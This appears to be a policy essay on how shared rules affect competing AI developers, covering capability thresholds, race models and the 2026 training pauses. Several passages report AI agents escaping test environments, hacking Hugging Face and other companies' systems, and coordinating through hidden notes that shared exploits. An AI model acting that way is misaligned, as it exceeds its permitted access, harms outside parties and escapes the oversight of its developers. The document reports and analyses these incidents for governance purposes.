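Rules triggered by a capability threshold would start to apply to rival developers at about the same time if their models reached the threshold together. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, so a lead of one point equals about 26 days. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores to show when five developers would have crossed a hypothetical threshold of 153 points.

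| Developer | First listed model at 153 or above | Release date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 11 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 20 weeks |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 26 weeks |

A small change in the threshold changes the result. At 155 points, OpenAI and Anthropic would have crossed on the same day, 5 February 2026, and Google two weeks later. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from December, missed 155 by 0.3 points on this list and scores just above it in another version of Epoch AI's data, which would move OpenAI's crossing eight weeks earlier. The uncertainty in a single model's score is often ten points or more, and at 14 points a year, ten points is nearly nine months of progress.

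Leads have become shorter since GPT-4, which topped the index for roughly a year. No later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. This is partly because OpenAI often replaces its own models. As a company, OpenAI held the record for six months, from 11 December 2025 until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. But Fable 5 came out less than seven weeks after OpenAI's best model and scored within half a point of it.

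General ability is only a proxy for the dangerous abilities that safety rules target. Companies' declarations under their own safety policies are more direct evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which adds protections against theft of the model and its use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All its earlier models had used the weaker Level 2 standard. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published eight weeks later on 17 July, treats ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product in that category.

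Neither company had established that its model was over the threshold. Anthropic's policy required the stronger standard unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which it had not yet done for Opus 4. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described its decision as precautionary. The eight-week gap partly reflects how cautious each company was and how quickly it could test.

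The companies' thresholds also differ. OpenAI had released o3, from the same family as ChatGPT agent, in April 2025 without putting it in the High category. Anthropic applied its stricter standard to Claude Opus 4, although that model was less capable overall than o3 on Epoch AI's index (143 against 147). The index doesn't measure biological knowledge in particular, so Opus 4 may have been stronger there. A regulator using one test for both companies could have found that they crossed the threshold in the opposite order, or with a different gap between them.

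In cyber security, the closest comparable decisions came in spring 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month and later treated the smaller GPT-5.5 Instant as High for both cyber security and biology. OpenAI says it was the first Instant model to reach High in either category. One company's models can therefore cross the same threshold many months apart, and the gap between two companies depends on which models are compared. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also set and test their own thresholds, so the dates on which they declare a threshold crossed would be no easier to compare.

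### What weakens the correlation

Two similarly capable models can fall on different sides of a compute threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores almost the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months earlier, but used about a seventh of the estimated training compute. V4-Pro's estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is just below the EU's threshold, while GPT-5's estimate is well above it. If DeepSeek's training compute grew fivefold a year from that level, the company would reach California's threshold in autumn 2027, more than two and a half years after xAI.

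Part of such a difference may come from reusing existing models. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would delay a developer's crossing by about 17 months without making its model less capable. They also write that a developer can often reach the same capability with about a hundredth of the training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer. They recommend that regulators account for both techniques when calculating a model's compute, which would bring the crossing dates of equally capable models closer together.

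Revenue tests, such as the $500 million line in the state laws, add a second threshold with its own gap, and the crossing-gap formula applies to it too. A start-up that passed 10^26 operations with $100 million in annual revenue, and tripled that revenue every year, would take about 18 months to reach $500 million and become subject to the heavier duties that its larger rivals already had.

Competitors also face different rules depending on their country and how they release their models. The federal framework, as reported, excludes DeepSeek on both grounds, however capable its models are. An American developer could avoid the framework by publishing its models' weights, as long as the exemption for open-weight models lasts.

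In Europe, the leading developers have made different choices about the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai aren't on the list. Euronews (2025) reported that when Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

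This split has a limited effect on correlation because the Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs. Only the safety chapter concerns the upper tier, and four of the five big American developers have signed it. If the Commission decided that a common practice under that chapter was inadequate, those four would probably all have to change it, while Meta would have to defend its own methods separately. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline to sign also miss out on the legal certainty that signatories get. Meta's risk from the EU is therefore somewhat more firm-specific than its rivals'.

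Developers that face the same restriction on the same day can still differ in how much they depend on the restricted product. SpaceX, which owns xAI's successor, now rents some of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. That income gives it some protection if regulators hold back its own models. But SpaceX could also lose money if a restriction on Anthropic reduced Anthropic's need for computing capacity.

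### The spread of scrutiny after one company's trouble

Officials can extend scrutiny from one developer to another much faster than a threshold would. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic, and about two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6. The two restrictions overlapped for only a few days. The two companies' exposure looks closely correlated over the whole summer, but only Anthropic faced a restriction during the first two weeks.

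The sequence alone doesn't prove that the action against Anthropic caused the request to OpenAI. Both companies had models with strong cyber abilities, and officials might have approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6 anyway. The two companies' exposure is correlated in either case, but a rival with weaker models would be safe if officials were responding to the models' abilities and not if they were responding to public alarm.

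By late summer, alarm had spread to the behaviour of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions AI acting outside human control among the risks that had recently drawn public attention. Enforcement began on 2 August, a date legislators had fixed two years earlier, so the timing wasn't a reaction to this concern. But it gave the Commission the power to fine every upper-tier provider while the concern was fresh, including those whose agents had caused no trouble.

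The clearest sign that developers expected shared scrutiny came on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He warned that rogue agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed his position within nine hours. Legislators were already pressing the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to pause development and outlaw the most advanced systems.

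Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it hadn't chosen. On that reading, the rivals expected new rules to cover all of them. If they had expected only one company to face consequences, the others would have had a reason to distance themselves from it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was more suspicious and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements would look like another attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. His interpretation also assumes that any resulting rule would apply to several companies.

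The joint safety commitment that the White House sought the same month covered six American companies, including Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders weren't among the four who spoke out on 12 September. It was only "morally binding", so the companies share a promise but not a legal restriction. Berkowitz found no similar calls for restraint in China.

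## How a shared rule changes the race between developers

A rule that binds rival developers at the same time slows them down only if it makes moving fast less attractive than being careful. Many shared rules don't change that comparison. A small game-theoretic model shows why.

### Two developers, careful or fast

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to build their next model carefully or fast. If both are careful, each earns 5. If only one goes fast, it earns 6 by reaching the market first, and the careful one earns 0. If both go fast, neither gets ahead, both take more risks and each earns 1.

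Without a rule, going fast is always the better choice. If its rival is careful, a developer earns 6 by going fast and 5 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it earns 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Both developers therefore go fast and earn 1 each, although they would each earn 5 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives A's payoff and then B's, with no rule and under three rules.

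| Choices (A, B) | No rule | Penalty of 2 for going fast, on both | The same penalty, on A only | Flat fee of 1, on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Fast, careful | 6, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 5, −1 |
| Careful, fast | 0, 6 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 | −1, 5 |
| Fast, fast | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| What they choose | Both fast | Both careful | A careful, B fast | Both fast |

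If both developers face a penalty of 2 for going fast, each does better by being careful. Going fast earns 4 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, while being careful earns 5 and 0. Both developers are therefore careful, so neither incurs the penalty and each earns 5. This means a developer could sincerely want to be penalised for going fast, as long as its rival faced the same penalty.

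If the penalty applies only to A, A is careful and B still goes fast, so A gets 0 and B gets 6. Compared with the free race, A loses 1 and B gains 5. A flat fee of 1 lowers both developers' payoffs but doesn't change their choices. They pay it whatever they choose, so going fast still earns 1 more than being careful.

To stop the race in this game, the expected penalty has to be greater than 1, the amount a developer gains by going fast. If regulators detect only 40 per cent of fast developers and the penalty is 2, the expected penalty is 0.8 and both developers race again.

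Most duties in the American state laws resemble the flat fee. A large developer in California has to publish a safety framework whether it takes four months or twelve to build its next model, and the fines are small compared with the revenue from a successful release. The EU's fines, which rise with turnover, could work more like the penalty of 2, but only if the European Commission used them against developers that had skimped on reducing risk.

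The payoffs are illustrative, and ranking them differently would change the game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar matrix to set out the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, then disputes it. The paper argues that racing increases various risks, that people may overestimate its rewards, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too.

Suppose that, because of those risks, a fast developer with a careful rival earns 4 instead of 6. Each developer then does best by matching what its rival does, so it will be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. A shared rule could work with hardly any penalty, because it would only have to reassure each developer that the other will be careful. The amount of enforcement a rule needs therefore depends partly on how much developers fear the consequences of going fast themselves.

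### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaces the choice between careful and fast with a sliding scale. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

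A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε has two effects to weigh. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

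s = µ / (e × n),

and teams take full precautions if the result is 1 or more. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 per cent for five. The risk also falls as µ rises, because cutting corners then adds little to a team's chance of winning.

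The model contains no regulator, but one can be added. In the two-team example with a 50 per cent risk, a rule forcing both teams to a safety level of 0.9 would cut the risk to 10 per cent. The more capable team would still win, because both scores would fall by the same amount, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45.

If the rule binds only one team, the other's best response is a safety level of about 0.75. The unbound team then wins 64 per cent of the time, and the overall risk is about 20 per cent. The bound team's expected payoff is 0.33, which is less than its rival's 0.48 but more than either team had in the free race. A one-sided rule is much less harmful here than in the two-choice game because a team whose rival has slowed down can slow down a little too and still be ahead.

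Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level according to its lead. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of just 0.1, and the average risk with two teams and µ = 1 rises from 50 to 67 per cent. This version is the closest to the present frontier, where benchmark scores are public and leads are short. In the model, developers race hardest when their capabilities are close, which is also when they cross thresholds together.

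*Information Hazards in AI Races*, a draft by the political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors, qualifies that finding. Teams that learn about each other's capabilities may cut corners if they find they are close, but may compete less if they find they are far apart. The draft adds a measure of how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory. More decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the conditions it examines. The journal version, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, applies the model to competition between countries.

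A shared rule could weaken the race between developers by making winning less valuable, without restricting how fast they work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds one such measure to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits.

Evolutionary models make weaker assumptions about how well developers calculate. Developers try a strategy and copy others that have done better, so successful strategies spread. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer must complete a number of rounds to win a final prize. A SAFE developer pays for precautions and advances at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer saves that cost and advances at a higher speed, v, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

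If the prize is so large that other payoffs hardly matter, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback and on v, the factor by which cutting corners speeds up development. Two SAFE developers do better than two UNSAFE ones when the risk is above 1 − 1/v. But an UNSAFE developer that meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize, so UNSAFE behaviour tends to spread unless the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v). When v is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. A rule that enforces precautions helps the developers when the risk is between the two. Above 78 per cent they would take precautions without the rule, and below 33 per cent it slows them down without benefiting them.

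The 33 per cent figure is a poor guide for public policy because the setback in this model hurts only the developer that took the risk. If an accident also harmed the public, a rule would be worth having at lower levels of risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds income from products sold during the race, which developers share in proportion to their speed. At v = 1.5, an UNSAFE developer competing with a SAFE one gets 60 per cent of the market in every round, so the SAFE developer loses sales long before anyone wins the prize.

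### How much a common rule could slow the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a shared rule would slow the race and reduce its risk. It models a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if three developers race and each puts half its compute into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a common rule instead set the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 per cent.

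A shared rule would have to be drastic to slow the takeoff much. Developers keep adding chips under any rule, so halving the share of compute that goes to research delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months. By Gan's formula, every developer would have to cut that share from 50 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent for the takeoff to last 69 months.

Gan gives two reasons why developers go faster alone than they would together. Each wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, removing the contest for the prize first eliminates more than 90 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, it eliminates 69 per cent. These shares depend on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for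 65 per cent of the difference at the higher risk and 44 per cent at the lower.

These results support the lesson of the two-choice game. If a rule made every developer spend a quarter of its compute on safety, up from 5 per cent, but did not limit research speed, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. Gan criticises the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the "morally binding" commitment that six companies signed in September, for the same omission. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so each signatory still gains as much as before by speeding up.

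The figures of 18 and 69 months depend on assumed inputs and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the length and danger of the takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The importance of the contest is therefore partly assumed. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would lead developers to choose that share.

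When only one developer slows down in Gan's model, its rivals slow down partially, as in the one-sided version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. According to Gan, in a related 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms share the risk of a disaster. They can race permanently if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

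### Delays, sprints and fixed costs

A mandatory delay that is the same length for every developer works much like the flat fee. Suppose developer A will finish a model in March and developer B in June, and regulators hold every finished model for three months. A releases in June and B in September. A still has its three-month lead, and each developer gains as much as before by finishing a month sooner.

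By contrast, a ban on releases before a fixed date removes the market advantage of finishing first. If nobody may release before September, A and B both release in September, even if A is ready first. The developers then have no reason to finish early, but they have a strong reason to use the extra months to improve their models.

Even a delay that is the same for every developer can reduce risk if safety research continues during it. With the values Gan uses, six weeks of safety research reduces the danger at each later stage by about 11 per cent, though a delay also prolongs exposure to existing models. Regulators could also tie the length of the delay to results. If developers had to wait until they had fixed the faults that testers found, a careless developer would wait longer than a careful one, which would discourage haste.

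Rules on release don't restrict training or internal use, so a short ban on release could speed up research. Chips that aren't serving customers can train the next model, and the company's engineers can use the unreleased model to help build it. Serving customers can take a lot of computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand after the launch of GPT-6 Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A long ban would probably slow research, since developers need revenue to pay for chips.

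*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a sequence of rules that would cover both training and release. Developers would submit a risk assessment before a large training run, and might eventually need regulators' approval to start it. Usage reports from data centres would help regulators detect undeclared runs. Regulators could also decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models. Approval before training would directly limit the speed of the race, but officials would have to judge a model that didn't yet exist.

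Developers may rush before a rule takes effect. If the penalty of 2 begins next year, this year's payoffs don't change, so both developers still go fast. An exemption for existing models, like the EU's two-year grace period, strengthens the incentive to go fast. Yet OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify. OpenAI seems to have valued the exemption less than a few more days of preparation, perhaps because it already met most of the duties. California's law gave developers less reason to hurry because it also covered those already above its threshold.

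Fixed compliance costs weigh more on followers. Spending $10 million a year on compliance takes 2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Belfield expects compliance to be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, and thinks that developers able to afford large training runs can generally afford the scrutiny. His argument is convincing for paperwork but less so for expensive security, which a follower may need to buy before it has many customers.

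Other safety costs grow with a developer's activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it monitors. Such a cost takes a similar share from large and small developers, but it can lengthen the leader's advantage. If precautions slowed everyone's progress by a fifth, a four-month lead would become a five-month lead.

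Costs that drive followers out might slow the race. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams means less risk, and in Gan's model, each developer races harder as the number of rivals grows. A regulator that wanted both a slow race and a competitive market would have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

### Developers outside the rule

When a rule slows some developers, the rivals it doesn't cover gain ground. Anthropic's chief executive estimates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a rule halved the American developers' pace and Chinese developers kept their current pace, a 6-month lead would disappear in a year and a 12-month lead in two years.

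That arithmetic assumes that the followers' progress doesn't depend on the leaders. It partly does, because followers learn from published research and from distillation, so slowing the leaders would probably slow the followers too. A 12-month lead might then last considerably longer than two years.

A penalty of 2 makes A and B careful towards each other, but against a third developer outside the rule, they are in the same position as the single firm that bore the penalty alone. They may end up with 0 while the outsider gets 6. As the outsider catches up, A and B have more reason to ask for an exemption or a weaker rule.

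Governments can't penalise a developer beyond their reach, but they may be able to bargain with it. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper, models an exchange in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. Such a bargain can hold even when neither side can verify the other's compliance. Whether it does depends largely on how far ahead the leader is, and under some conditions the lead must be neither too small nor too large.

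### The slowdowns of 2026

Three times in the second half of 2026, a leading developer slowed its training although no rule required it to. This never happens in the two-choice game, so the episodes test how well the game describes real companies.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach "Critical", a level of cyber ability that its safety policy treats as especially dangerous. It responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for the latest models it meant to release.

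OpenAI's August post describes a partial slowdown. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold beyond the two weeks. A significant number of Astra's workloads also had to wait until they met new security requirements. The company wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

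The second pause, in September, lasted 11 days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that it followed another escape by OpenAI's agents from a secure test environment, despite the company's earlier security improvements. On 23 October, OpenAI described stronger containment in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by then the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and had barred internet access during frontier training.

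Anthropic's slowdown came at an earlier stage of development. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. Customers kept their access to existing models.

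It is hard to know how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the compute for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another pointed to the transfer of researchers as a real sacrifice. Details of how Anthropic used the compute would settle the question, but it hasn't published them.

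Little in the rivals' behaviour suggests that one company's pause led the others to stop. OpenAI had resumed training by late October, before Anthropic's delay began, so the slowdowns didn't overlap. OpenAI's August post mentions no rival slowing down alongside the company. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he was open to a pause coordinated with other developers, but that they might be hard to persuade. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

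There is also little sign that rivals gained from the pauses. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would slow Astra's release, launched the model within about five weeks, by 11 September, and then had more demand than it could serve. If OpenAI had suffered the game's full penalty for being careful, a payoff of 0, it probably would not have had to turn subscribers away.

The pauses were probably too short to show the effect. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, which at the recent pace of progress equals about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Anthropic's six weeks equal 1.6 points. Even if the pauses had stopped all progress, differences this small would not be visible in the benchmark results.

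OpenAI's decisions are still consistent with a race, because its haste was already hurting the company. Its models had attacked other companies' systems, and a further escape could have brought lawsuits or government action against OpenAI in particular. These consequences resemble the setback in the evolutionary model, which falls on the developer that took the risk. A developer will slow down without any rule when its expected loss from an accident exceeds its gain from going fast.

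Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way because it didn't follow an incident. Amodei's own explanation is that care has commercial rewards. He writes that job candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that other companies become more interested in a practice after losing a few candidates over it. If he is right, the payoff for being careful while a rival moves fast is well above 0. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with Anthropic having just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic could also afford a six-week delay more easily than a developer short of money.

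The simple game seems most accurate for longer pauses. Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing what could happen if one developer paused and others didn't. Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed in September that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress. He still rejects an outright halt. The companies have been willing to accept delays of a few weeks on their own, but not to slow down indefinitely while their rivals continue.

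## Shared exposure and cooperation between developers

A developer that won't slow down for long on its own can seek an agreement with its rivals or ask a government to restrict them all. Correlated exposure encourages both, because if one company's accident can bring new rules for the others, each has a stake in how safely its rivals work and in what the rules require. But companies that lobby together can shape rules to protect their own position, and competition law limits what they may agree to in private.

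### Why developers care about rivals' accidents

Suppose each of five developers has a 4 per cent chance each year of causing an accident so serious that lawmakers impose costly rules on all five. If the risks are independent, the chance of such rules in a given year is 1 − 0.96^5, or 18.5 per cent. A developer that halves its own risk reduces this to 16.8 per cent. If it instead gives its four rivals a technique that halves their risks, the chance falls to 11.5 per cent. For a developer that would lose $10 billion under the rules, sharing the technique is worth about $700 million a year. Halving its own risk is worth about $170 million, not counting the direct cost of an accident.

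The incentive can reverse if officials punish only the company that had the accident, because its customers may move to a rival. Let q be the probability that an accident leads to rules for everyone, L the rival's loss under those rules, and G the rival's gain if officials restrict only the company responsible. On average, the accident hurts the rival when qL > (1 − q)G, which is the same as

q > G / (G + L).

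A developer that would lose $10 billion if a rival's accident led to rules for everyone, and gain $5 billion if it did not, should want to prevent its rivals' accidents when more than a third of them would lead to such rules.

Accidents at different companies can also have similar causes. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test. Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured the test, which gave the model internet access. Irregular called this the same type of error that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A prompt warning from one developer is more useful when the others run similar tests.

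After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because milder versions had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Developers also share an interest in predictable enforcement. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI could not tell from any published standard whether its next model would face the same treatment. Both companies could have planned better with such a standard.

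Developers agree less about what the rules should contain, because their businesses differ. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Masnick (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among the original signatories, and that OpenAI and Google signed within days. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign the letter.

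### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The best-known case of rivals policing one another after an accident comes from American nuclear power. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier without serious harm, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

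Within about two months of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had other owners shut down their reactors of the same make for changes. It issued no new operating licences for most of a year and then imposed new requirements on every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the period *Hostages of Each Other*, because each operator's future depended on the industry's worst performer.

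In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. About every two years it sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators. The team watches control-room and maintenance work, compares it with INPO's standards, and gives managers a list of weaknesses and a grade from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also studies incidents at every plant and circulates the lessons, a practice that might have prevented the failure of communication after Davis-Besse.

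The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could not close a plant, so its influence depended on who learned the grades it gave plants. Its president revealed them at a yearly meeting of the operators' chief executives. An executive whose plant had a poor grade had to face peers whose own plants he was putting at risk. The operators' mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

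Peer pressure sometimes failed without action by the regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

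American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and changes in ownership gave operators new reasons to run plants well.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because most electricity companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so an operator lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from OpenAI could learn valuable secrets about Anthropic's next model. No federal agency licenses frontier developers, so an AI version of INPO would also lack the threat of federal action that finally brought change at Peach Bottom.

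Developers could more easily copy INPO's practice of circulating lessons. In August 2026 two OpenAI researchers told a security conference how the Hugging Face incident developed. According to the account Nolan cites, agents struggling with test tasks in May began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and eventually used it to share partial exploits and divide up work. Another developer could search its own records for the same pattern without learning anything about how OpenAI trains its models.

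### From parallel plans to a White House accord

By July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. All three favoured independent testing and a US-led body but differed on Washington's role, as Constantin found in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026). The government was meanwhile discussing voluntary release standards with developers, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies then discussed joint standards privately, before Amodei's essay of 12 September.

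That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, so that they could examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require it of the others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants to use the time for research on aligning models, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

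Musk, Altman and Hassabis gave general endorsements the same day, and none of them named a maximum pace or a starting date. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz notes that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body is modelled on the US regulator of brokers and investment firms. That regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private organisation that writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes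 that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they now hope to launch the body without federal oversight by early 2027.

A private AI body would differ greatly from its model, FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, and federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. A developer that disliked the AI body's ruling could presumably leave.

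On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company promised to adopt:

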